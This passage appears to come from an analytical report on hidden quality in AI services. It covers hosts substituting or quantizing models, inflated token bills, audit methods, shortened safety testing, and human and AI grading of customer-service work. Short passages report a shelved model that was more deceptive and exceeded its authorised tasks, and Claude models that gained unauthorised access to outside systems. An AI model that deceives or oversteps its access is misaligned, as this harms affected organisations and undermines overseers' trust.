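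Customers may judge AI more strictly than human staff. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a survey of 1,001 American adults in which 13.6 per cent trusted AI to handle complex requests. About 85 per cent said they would be likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. In CFI Group's 2007 survey, call centres staffed by people solved only about four problems in five. Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, commissioned the new survey, so it had an interest in showing that existing systems annoy people and that customers would accept a good one.

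Alibaba's system dates from 2024, and current models would probably hand over fewer chats. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how customers and supervisors behave than to how well AI performs now.

### Other reasons to deploy too early

Fear of falling behind, rather than price pressure, may explain why some firms deploy AI they have not checked. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova describes, 64 per cent said this fear led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only a quarter of AI projects had delivered the expected return. A firm that buys AI because its rivals do may check too little even when it could easily judge the results.

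Investors may add to the pressure. Leggett noted that Klarna's strongest push for AI roughly coincided with preparations for its stock-market listing, which took place in September 2025. Fortune reported that Siemiatkowski had also presented the company's results through an AI-generated version of himself, which he said was meant to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. Investors can see headcount and revenue per employee, but they can't easily see whether customers get correct answers. The hidden-quality argument might therefore apply to shareholders even if customers notice bad service.

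Other firms may be using AI as an excuse for job cuts. In *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, Zillman (2026) uses "AI-washing" to mean job cuts that companies falsely blame on AI. In February 2026, a Gartner analyst said that most recent cuts in customer service were partly due to the wider economy rather than automation alone (Gartner, 2026), and S&P Global came to a similar conclusion about job cuts in general. When AI is only an excuse, service may get worse because fewer people are answering the phone, and better testing of the AI would not help.

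Another Gartner survey covered 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80 per cent of the companies had reduced their workforce, but they earned no better return than the rest, according to Angelo (2026). One would expect this if many firms cut staff because of fashion or misjudgement. But struggling firms may have cut more staff, which would hide a real benefit.

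The reversals suggest that firms correct mistakes they can see. McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering after the system added bacon to an ice cream and rang up 260 Chicken McNuggets for one customer. The trial had run for three years, so the correction was not especially quick. The problems at McDonald's, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank were all visible to customers or staff, so haste and enthusiasm probably explain much of what has gone wrong in public.

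### Failures that nobody notices

This conclusion applies only to the failures that came to light. Suppose an AI system makes two kinds of mistake, each 1,000 times a year. In one, it misunderstands the question, and 90 per cent of customers notice. In the other, it wrongly tells customers that they are not entitled to something, and 2 per cent notice. The firm could receive up to 900 complaints about the first kind and 20 about the second, so if it works through its complaints, it will fix the first problem and probably never find the second.

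Mistakes in the customer's favour are also more likely to be discovered. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the error was discovered because a customer tried to claim the refund.

Deloitte's errors were found because the government published the report and an expert in the subject happened to read it closely. Most consultancy reports stay inside the client's organisation, so outside experts never see them. In a hospital, when a model fails to raise an alarm and the patient deteriorates, the case may look just like one that nobody could have predicted. The hospital can tell the difference only by comparing the model's predictions with patients' outcomes, and in 2024 about four in ten of the hospitals using these models did not report doing so.

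## What AI suppliers do when customers cannot check

A deployer that relies on its supplier's tests assumes that the supplier delivers the system it tested. Researchers have checked this most closely for companies that host open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Many hosts sell the same model under the same name, and customers can compare their prices per token on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 endpoints there (online addresses that accept requests) for one mid-sized model, Qwen3.8-27B. Few real markets resemble the laboratory ones more closely, because the sellers offer nominally the same product and buyers can see its price but not its quality.

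### How a host can cut costs unseen

A host can use fewer chips by storing a model's weights less precisely, which engineers call quantization. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The loss of quality varies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, switching to 8 bits cut a small Llama model's score on a mathematics test from 20 to 15 per cent, but a much larger Llama model scored 36 per cent either way. Many hosts openly state that they use 8 or 4 bits, so quantization is cheating only if the customer paid for something else.

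| What the host does | How it gains | Kind of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Uses lower precision than it advertises | Needs fewer chips | Overcharging, plus undertreatment if answers get worse |
| Sends some requests to a smaller model | Pays less per answer | Overcharging, plus undertreatment if answers get worse |
| Drops the start of long conversations | Processes less text | Undertreatment, if the customer needed that text |
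| Reports more tokens than the model produced | Bills for more | Overcharging |
| Makes the model reason at needless length | Bills for more | Overtreatment |

The last two are easiest with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *CoIn* (2025) explains that customers of some services pay for this working but see only the answer, and that the hidden part is often much longer than the answer. A host could report a false count, or pad the working with filler in case somebody inspects it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes a subtler method, in which the host adds a hidden instruction to think in as many steps as possible. The customer then gets all the computing she pays for, but she did not need it.

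*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 live services for inflated bills and found behaviour consistent with them at 7. Tricks for lengthening replies eventually stop working as more are applied, so the test has the customer apply one herself. If it has little effect, the host may already have used a similar trick. This is grounds for suspicion but not proof, since some models may write long replies without one.

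### Moonshot's tests of companies that host Kimi

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, sells access to them and also tests other hosts. Its tests focus on tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to another program, such as a search engine. A call is valid if it follows the format the program requires. The figures below come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* and are for an early version, Kimi K2.

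| Who ran the model | Tool calls | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (Turbo service) | 1,398 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% |
| Infinigence | 1,257 | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 1,299 | 100% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 1,305 | 99.8% |
| Chutes | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% |
| vLLM (free software) | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| SGLang (free software) | 1,269 | 73.1% |
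| Volc | 1,330 | 72.9% |
| Baseten | 1,243 | 72.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,277 | 72.4% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% |

Moonshot also scored whether the model called tools at the right times, with a threshold of 80 per cent. Groq scored 69.5 per cent and Nebius 50.6 per cent, so a host can produce valid calls and still make them at the wrong times.

The hosts at the bottom of the table could have scored that badly without cheating. vLLM and SGLang, which are free programs for running models, did barely better, although nobody was selling anything. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains how an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM without any adjustments got only 218 valid tool calls, compared with about 1,300 on Moonshot's own service.

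He traced the failures to three faults. The software left out the marker for the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the customer's text instead of replying. It also converted empty messages into a format that the model's template could not handle, which put stray code into the conversation. Finally, it discarded usable tool calls because their labels did not exactly match the expected format. After he and Moonshot's engineers fixed most of this, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007).

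Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the customer had not offered. Moonshot's own service has a component called the Enforcer that makes such calls impossible, and vLLM had nothing like it. Volc, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Together all scored within about four points of vLLM, so the most likely explanation is that they ran similar software without an Enforcer. They might also have used lower precision, but the figures don't particularly suggest it.

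Even an honest host can have checked too little. Five outside hosts reached 100 per cent on the same model, so the fault was avoidable, and customers of the other hosts got a worse product whether or not anyone intended it. If each tool call has an independent 28 per cent chance of failing, a task that needs five calls will avoid any failure only about 19 per cent of the time. Economists who study credence goods call this undertreatment, but here the seller may not have known about it because it had not checked.

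Moonshot AI traced many customers' disappointing test scores to wrong settings, such as the one that controls how random the model's replies are. It then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Moonshot worries that customers will blame its model for a host's mistakes, which gives it a good reason to check on their behalf. It also competes with these hosts, so it gains when they look bad. But it publishes most of its tests for others to repeat, and gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

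The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on 16 graphics processors, a small expense for a host. Few customers would run the tests themselves, so published results are probably more useful to them. Moonshot AI states in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that it aims to let customers choose hosts on performance, "not just cost and speed".

### Shadow resellers and gateways

The evidence of deception is stronger for resellers that do not disclose how they obtain access to models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services selling access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three of the services in late 2025.

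Fingerprinting identifies the model behind an endpoint by putting a fixed set of questions to it and finding the known model whose replies are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints tested this way matched a model other than the one advertised. In trials with known models, the method wrongly reported a mismatch 3 per cent of the time when the endpoint served the advertised model, so chance errors would explain fewer than one of the eleven.

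Which model the customers actually got is less certain. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a free model with only 9 billion weights, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam. A model that small could hardly do so well, so any substitute was probably stronger. In a third, more convincing case, a service charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its replies matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small free model. The two models score almost the same on graduate-level science questions, 45 and 43 per cent, but 14 and 3 per cent on the mathematics exam, so a customer with undemanding questions might never notice the switch.

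The worst results came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. Google's own Gemini-2.5-flash service answered 84 per cent of medical licensing test questions correctly, but all three resellers' versions scored about 37 per cent. The researchers suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. But the three scores were nearly the same, so a shared technical fault, such as cutting replies off too early, could also be the cause.

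Customers who paid more did not clearly get better quality. The sample of 24 endpoints is too small to establish the conclusion in *Real Money, Fake Models* that price does not predict quality. For each increase in price equal to the official price, the loss of accuracy was about 1.4 points smaller, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 6 points smaller to 3 points larger.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through a single account. They trained software to recognise each model from the accuracy and structure of its answers. The software identified 97 per cent of replies from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5, and the software identified between 89 and 97 per cent of replies as GPT-5 at five of them,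 and between 13 and 71 per cent at the other four.

Price was a poor guide here too. One gateway charged $2.30 for a set of GPT-4o requests that cost $2.27 directly from OpenAI, and the software recognised 97 per cent of its GPT-5 replies. Another charged $8.50 for the same requests, and the software recognised 35 per cent of its GPT-5 replies. This second gateway also billed for about 80 per cent more output tokens than OpenAI did. The study does not explain the extra tokens, which could come from a wordier model or from padding.

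Eight of the ten gateways charged for GPT-4o exactly what their own price lists and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 per cent too much. Customers could have found this by multiplying the listed prices by the reported token counts, so some sellers evidently overcharge even when it is easy to catch them. The study also found that one gateway's GPT-4o usually failed to retrieve facts from early in a long conversation, while OpenAI's own service always retrieved them, perhaps because the gateway had dropped the start of the conversation.

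These sellers are probably not typical of AI suppliers. Of the 17 shadow resellers, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and four have since closed. Such sellers have little future business to lose, so reputation theory predicts that they will cheat. Customers often use these services because they cannot buy from the developer, which also makes it harder for them to leave. There is much less evidence against established hosts.

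### A statistical test for substitution

Mei and colleagues developed a four-step test that needs only the text of its replies from an endpoint, but the auditor must have her own copy of the advertised model.

1. The auditor sends the endpoint 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. She runs each reply through her own copy, which shows how likely the model was to write each token. The less likely the token, the higher its surprisal *s*. She compares this with the surprisal *H* that the model would produce on average at that point, and combines the differences over the whole reply into a score, *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*², where *σ*² is the variance of the surprisal. A typical reply scores close to 0, and a score above 3 is very unusual.
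3. Honest hosts choose different temperatures, the setting for how random replies are, and this moves all the scores up or down together. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the 200 scores balance out around zero, and uses the scores at that temperature.
4. She counts the replies that still score above 3. If there are more than a set number, she flags the endpoint. To set that number, she simulates honest hosts with 16 to 19 different combinations of settings and makes it high enough that none of them would be flagged more than 5 per cent of the time.

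Suppose a host sends 20 of the 200 requests to a cheaper model. Changing the temperature cannot make those 20 replies look normal, because most of the others came from the real model. In one version of the test, up to 7 replies could score above 3, so the auditor would catch the host if 8 of the 20 did.

An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes two to eight minutes of computing. Mei and colleagues ran the test on 26 endpoints they classed as honest. The false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent and was below 1 per cent for most endpoints. To measure how often the test detects substitution, they mixed replies from other models into genuine ones. With 10 per cent of replies swapped, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

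The three failures all involved the previous release of the same model. The test caught it at most 42 per cent of the time, and never caught it in one setting. It also failed to detect 4-bit versions when replies were short. The test cannot check a closed model such as GPT-5, because outsiders have no copy to compare it with.

Mei and colleagues relied mainly on hosts' own descriptions to decide which endpoints served the advertised model. But if several of the 26 endpoints had been serving a very different model, the test would probably have flagged them repeatedly. The low false-alarm rates are therefore also modest evidence that established hosts mostly serve the model they advertise.

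A cheap test could make honesty profitable for more hosts, because sellers need a smaller profit margin to stay honest when cheating is more likely to be detected. This works only if customers run such tests or read the results, and then leave hosts that fail. In *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, Cao, Wang and colleagues analyse a customer who spreads many requests over several suppliers and can shift business between them. They prove that she can make near-honest behaviour worthwhile for suppliers, but can guarantee herself only about as much value as the second-best supplier could offer.

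### Why a difference is not proof of cheating

Tests of this kind detect when replies differ from what the advertised model would write, but honest hosts' replies can differ too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared pairs of providers selling the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs, because of differences in numerical precision and in the software that did the calculations. Customers might want to know about those differences, but they are much less serious than selling a 9-billion-weight model as GPT-5.

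Hosts also often add their own instructions, called a system prompt, to each request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that after such additions, two established text-based tests wrongly flagged honest hosts 67 and 53 per cent of the time. The paper proposes a test that offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one it picks. Added instructions rarely change these choices, so the false-alarm rate fell to 7 per cent. The test also told apart all 630 pairs of different models it was tried on. It can check resellers of closed models by comparing their model's choices with those from the developer's own service.

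### A cryptographic audit

A cooperative host can offer much stronger evidence. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose that the host first publish a cryptographic commitment to the full-precision model, a short code that reveals nothing about the model but would no longer match if the host changed it. With each answer, the host records the scores that the running model gave to possible next tokens and sends the customer a commitment to those scores.

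The auditor poses as an ordinary customer. After she receives a reply, when the host can no longer change its records, she reveals who she is and demands proof. The host must then run the same reply through the full-precision model, inside a protected part of a processor that the host cannot tamper with. The processor certifies how far the recorded scores were from the correct ones, without revealing the model.

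Small differences between the two sets of probabilities are normal because computers round numbers. For a large Llama model, the probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017 per cent of tokens when the host was honest. The share was 1.7 per cent when the host secretly used 8-bit numbers and 11 per cent when it used a smaller model.

A single audit catches an 8-bit reply only 1 to 10 per cent of the time, but the auditor can run many audits. Suppose a host cheats on one request in ten and each audit of a dishonest reply has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. Each random audit then has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching the host, and 3,000 audits in a day have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Guo and colleagues recommend waiting for four positive results before accusing anyone, which lowers the daily chance to about a third, but the host would still almost certainly be caught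 within a month.

Keeping the records slows the service by only 0.3 to 1 per cent, but each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as an ordinary reply. Three thousand proofs take as much running time as 1.2 to 2.7 million replies. That is negligible for a company that answers a billion requests a day, but a host that answers a million a day would spend more time on proofs than on replies. The system would burden small hosts most, and they have less of a reputation to protect.

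Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that their method would also expose inflated token counts, but did not test this. The commitment also cannot show that a closed model is the one whose test scores the company advertised, so somebody would have to check that separately.

### What a determined cheat can still do

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examined in 2025 how a host might evade the tests available at the time. Asking a model for its name revealed at most its family, and the host could instruct it to give a different name. Software trained to tell 8-bit versions from the originals did no better than chance. An established statistical test became useless when only a fifth of the replies came from the altered model. The test by Mei and colleagues often detects substitution even when it affects only 10 per cent of replies, although the substitutes it catches are mostly different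 models rather than lower-precision copies.

A host can also recognise the questions in well-known benchmarks and send only those to the real model. Auditors can make this harder by staying anonymous and using prompts that look ordinary. The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens reveal more than its text, but in March 2025 several large providers, including Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service, did not disclose them. The paper therefore favours protected hardware that certifies which model is running. Hosts using this hardware served about 3 per cent fewer tokens under heavy load and 15 per cent fewer with a single user. But installation is voluntary, and hosts that secretly substitute other models will not install it.

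Even a perfect test would show only which model the customer got, not whether it suits her task. The genuine Gemini-2.5-flash still got about one in six of the medical questions wrong. These tests provide verifiability, which had almost no effect on its own in the laboratory.

### Testing before a model is released

Developers decide how long to test a new model before they sell it, and customers can see very little of this process. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to assess new models for danger, down from months. People familiar with the work blamed the pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing.

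However, two AI suppliers shelved or delayed models for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

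In these cases, suppliers face much more pressure to release quickly than to lower prices. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $300 million a month and a team of testers costs $5 million a month. Two more months of testing would cost $10 million in wages, which would hardly affect what customers pay, but would delay $600 million of sales. Some of those sales would still come later, but customers who had moved to a rival might not return.

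The hidden-quality argument still applies when developers compete on release time instead of price. Customers can see when a model comes out and how well it scores on benchmarks, but not how long the developer looked for faults, so a developer that tests for longer loses sales and gets little credit. Larger profit margins help less here, however, because they also increase the profit lost with each month of delay.

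OpenAI gave up a release date because of a test that customers would not have known about. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, in which sellers do only what customers can see. But business customers would probably soon have noticed a model that exceeded its instructions, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation. Its decision is weaker evidence of how a developer handles faults that would take years to surface.

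It is also compatible with the 2025 report. A company that tests for only a few days can still act on what it finds, but it will catch the obvious problems and miss the ones that take two months to appear. Anthropic's delay came before training, so it shows that a developer will sometimes give up time for safety, but not how thoroughly it tests a finished model.

The public record is probably also skewed. Companies have good reason to announce delays made for safety, but shortened tests usually become known only through leaks. Unless outside assessors can see the testing itself, a few announcements and leaks are a poor basis for judging whether it has become more or less thorough overall.

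## Sampling and scoring the work

A client can judge a service by its work even without knowing much about how the supplier tested it. Call centres have long done this by recording calls and having trained scorers listen to some of them. The scorers fill in a standard form, with questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer and acknowledged the problem. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) puts the usual sample at under 5 per cent of calls and notes that the scores affect agents' pay and promotion. Centres therefore have several scorers rate the same call and compare their answers, so that an agent's score depends less on who listened.

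A recording shows that an agent promised a refund, but not whether the money arrived, so some centres call customers back to ask. Others use mystery shoppers, who pose as customers, as the undercover passengers did in Athens taxis. A mystery shopper already knows the correct answer to the problem she brings, while someone scoring an ordinary call may not know the correct answer to the customer's problem.

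### What happened when the checks seemed to stop

*Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment on call-backs at an American company that raised money for charities by telephone. There were 768 callers at 16 sites, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*. Callers earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges, and the company paid it before the donations arrived, so they could earn more by inventing pledges.

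To discourage this, the company phoned some of the donors within hours. It told callers and their supervisors about bad pledges at the end of each week and deducted them from the bonus. The company treated a bad pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. It counted donors who had changed their minds separately, as bad luck.

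Each call-back cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over 60 weeks the company had already cut the share of pledges it checked from 25 to 10 per cent. In June 1994 it cut the share to 5 per cent at 12 sites. At the other four it raised the share to 25 per cent but told staff about only some of the results, as if it had checked 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. Neither the callers nor their supervisors knew about the experiment. The company could therefore measure cheating accurately even where staff saw no sign of checks.

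On average, there were about two suspicious pledges for every 100 verified ones. The table shows how much higher this ratio was than when staff saw the results of checks on 25 per cent of pledges.

| Checks that staff could see | Rise in the ratio, all 16 sites | Rise in the ratio, four experimental sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 2% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
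| 0% | 0.031 | 0.031 |

A full-time caller collected roughly 160 pledges a week, so a rise of 0.03 amounts to about five more suspicious pledges a week. The effect of smaller cuts is less clear, because the figure of 0.019 comes mostly from the 12 sites outside the experiment, where something else may have changed in the same weeks. Cheating rose most when the checks seemed to stop altogether.

Many employees did not change their behavior, and in a typical week of the experiment the median caller had virtually no suspicious pledges. Of 39 surveyed callers at the site that first had no checks, 16 had more suspicious pledges in the second week than in the first. Their group's total rose from 81 to 124, while the number of donors who had changed their minds fell from 40 to 27, so those donors do not explain the increase.

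Nobody told the callers that the checks had stopped, but they could infer it from their reports. Nagin and colleagues calculate that if the company checked 10 per cent of pledges, a caller who invented four a week would still get a clean report about one week in four. If three such callers compared reports, the probability that all three would be clean by chance would be only 1.6 per cent.

Callers who thought well of the company reacted less. Among them, each suspicious pledge that went unreported was followed by 0.9 more suspicious pledges the next week, compared with 1.6 among the rest. But callers who expected to struggle to find an equivalent job reacted more strongly, although they had more to lose. This counts against the idea that a valuable future relationship keeps people honest. Nagin and colleagues suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that some of these callers may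 have had trouble controlling their impulses and known that this hurt their job prospects.

The experiment covers one company with high staff turnover, and only two sites ever had no visible checks. It is still unusually good evidence, because the company changed the visible checks and kept measuring the cheating.

Full records can reveal cheating that a supervisor would not hear. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, hired 81 people to raise donations by phone for one shift each and compared their call sheets with the phones' dialling records. Some received a flat $12 an hour. Others received $8, plus another $8 if they raised more than a co-worker. This second group more often skipped people who had never donated and lied about the result. Raising the basic wage to $16 reduced the cheating. The callers had no particular reason to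 think anyone would check the dialling records, which took a lot of time to go through.

### How many checks a sample needs

Call-backs discourage cheating because callers don't know which pledges the company will check. A sample that is meant to find mistakes has to be large enough to contain some. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of calls, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* randomly chosen calls is

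1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A sample must contain about 3,000 calls for a 95 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 1,000 calls. Review time depends on the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) reports that reviewers needed 24 to 36 minutes for each conversation between a customer and an AI voice agent. The table assumes half an hour per review.

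| How often the failure occurs | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 150 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

The usual sample is far too small to find an agent's rare mistakes. An agent who takes 65 calls a day handles about 1,300 a month, so a 5 per cent sample contains 65 calls. If the agent makes a certain mistake once in every 1,000 calls, the sample has about a 6 per cent chance of including it. Samples of this size mainly show everyday habits, such as whether the agent is polite and follows the script.

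Even if 300 checks find no failures, the true failure rate could be close to 1 per cent, which would affect about 1,000 customers a year at a service with 100,000 conversations. These figures assume that the scorer recognises every failure. If she recognises only half, she needs twice as many checks to rule out the same failure rate.

### What complete records change

AI makes sampling easier when one model does work that would otherwise be split among many people. A call centre with 100 agents would need to check 3,000 calls from each, or 300,000 in all, to look for one-in-1,000 failures in every agent's work. If a single AI model handles all the calls, 3,000 are enough. This works only while the model and its instructions stay the same, and the sample can miss a fault that affects one small group of customers. A deployer can address this by sampling such groups separately, for example by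 checking refund requests from bereaved relatives.

The deployer may not need to sample, because another AI model can score the transcript of every conversation. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three low-priced language models each gave about 5,000 verdicts on whether a text met a particular criterion, at a total cost of roughly $2 for the cheapest model and $20 for the most expensive. At those prices, a ten-question form would cost between 0.4 and 4 cents per conversation, though long conversations would cost more. A person who took half an hour per conversation would need 50,000 hours to score 100,000 conversations.

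AI grading could greatly weaken the pressure to skimp. If checking costs 4 cents per conversation instead of the 20 in the earlier example, a supplier needs only a fifth of the margin to stay honest, and even less if clients can run the grader themselves. This depends on whether the grader finds the mistakes that matter.

Such a review can be very large. When the AI company Anthropic looked for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, it filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An earlier, much narrower search had missed one of the four incidents because it left out some of the relevant transcripts, so keeping a complete record does not ensure that a review will find every incident.

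### One fault, repeated everywhere

If one human agent out of 100 misunderstands the refund policy, about 1 per cent of callers get the wrong answer, whereas an AI model that misunderstands it may give the wrong answer to everyone who asks the same question on the same day.

The number of people harmed before anyone notices a fault depends mainly on the share of conversations the deployer checks. If it checks 1 per cent, each failure has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the deployer finds its first failure after 100 have occurred, on average. About 300 must occur before it has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With a 5 per cent sample, these numbers fall to 20 and about 60. The numbers are the same for common and rare faults, but a rare fault takes longer to reach them. Once the deployer has found a fault, it can correct it for all customers at once, whereas a call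 centre would have to retrain its staff.

Updates cause a different problem, because a sample only measures the version of the model it came from. A deployer that checks 100 conversations a day needs 30 days to collect 3,000. If the supplier updates the model every two weeks, the deployer gets only 1,400 checks of each version, and its chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure falls to 75 per cent. Tests for model substitution can sometimes detect that a model has changed, but they don't measure whether its advice has got worse. The deployer can partly make up for this by putting customers' past questions to the new version before release and comparing its answers with the old version's.

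### AI graders against human experts

The study by Singh and colleagues is the closest to call-centre practice. Three trained people scored 242 conversations between an AI voice agent and telecom and retail customers, and a fourth, senior scorer settled cases where they disagreed widely. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the same conversations using the same definitions. The human figures in the table come from one of the three scorers.

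| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: took no more turns than necessary | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Telecom: got confirmation before irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: completed the task after mishearing the customer | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Retail: took no more turns than necessary | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Retail: got confirmation before irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
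| Retail: completed the task after mishearing the customer | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The AI graders' scores were close to the human scorer's on efficiency, which is easy to measure, but far from them on safety in the telecom conversations. Singh and colleagues describe the human scoring as stricter on safety, but the paper defines a high score as meaning that the agent asked for confirmation, so the AI graders were much harsher. One likely reason is that the agent sometimes did the safe thing by transferring the customer to a person, and the graders could not settle whether that was caution or failure.

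Graders can waste reviewers' time by being too harsh or hide failures by being too generous. When the agent had misheard a telecom customer, the human scorer found that it completed the task about 5% of the time, while the AI graders put the figure at around 30%. The other two people also gave low scores, though one of them gave scores close to the AI graders' in one version of the test. Both AI graders are now old models, and Singh and colleagues work for Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software.

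Better results come from tasks with a clear answer. *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that sorted retail conversations by topic and by what the customer wanted. Its labels closely matched the human labels on 12,980 records, with a score of 0.93 out of 1. Only one person had labelled each record, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. It is also much easier to tell that a customer asked about a refund than to tell whether she was entitled to one.

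A grader judges correctness much better when given the right answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader checked answers to questions about statutes against the official answers and agreed with human raters 88 per cent of the time. It caught about 97 per cent of the wrong answers but rejected 15 per cent of the right ones.

At those rates, a deployer with 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain wrong advice, would get nearly 16,000 alerts, about 94 per cent of them false. Reviewing the alerts would take about 7,900 hours, which is far less than the 50,000 needed to review every conversation but still a lot of work. These figures also assume that the deployer has an official answer to each customer's question, which it could have given to the assistant beforehand.

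A grader that works well on human agents may do worse on AI ones. *BenGER* (2026) compared AI graders with people who marked solutions to German legal problems without knowing who had written them. The AI and human scores were almost the same on average, but their correlation on whether the result was correct was 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for those written by AI. A call centre that tested its grader on old recordings of human agents could therefore trust it too much after switching to AI.

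Graders also react to details that should not matter. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at the call-scoring company Observe.AI had 18 models score 3,000 real call transcripts, then changed details such as the agent's name or politeness. Depending on the model, 5.4 to 13.0 per cent of the yes-or-no verdicts flipped. Telling the models the agent's past scores flipped up to 16.4 per cent. A deployer should probably not tell a grader that the assistant it is scoring usually does well.

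### Graders that make the same mistakes

A deployer might hope to solve these problems by asking several AI graders and trusting the majority. This works well only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had graders choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. With ten graders, built from five small models with two sets of instructions each, the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. If *n* graders' errors have an average correlation *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

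*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Here that is about 3.5.

More capable models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on about 0.6 per cent of examples. They made the same error on roughly 5 per cent, 7.7 times as often. By this estimate, when one of them is wrong, checking its answer against a second model's would reveal the error only about four times in ten.

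The true overlap may be smaller, because some of the trusted labels are probably wrong. When a label is wrong, all the accurate graders will disagree with it, which looks like a shared error. If half of the models' apparent errors were actually caused by wrong labels, most of the overlap could disappear. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the result for the ten small graders. But those graders made so many mistakes that a few wrong labels would matter less.

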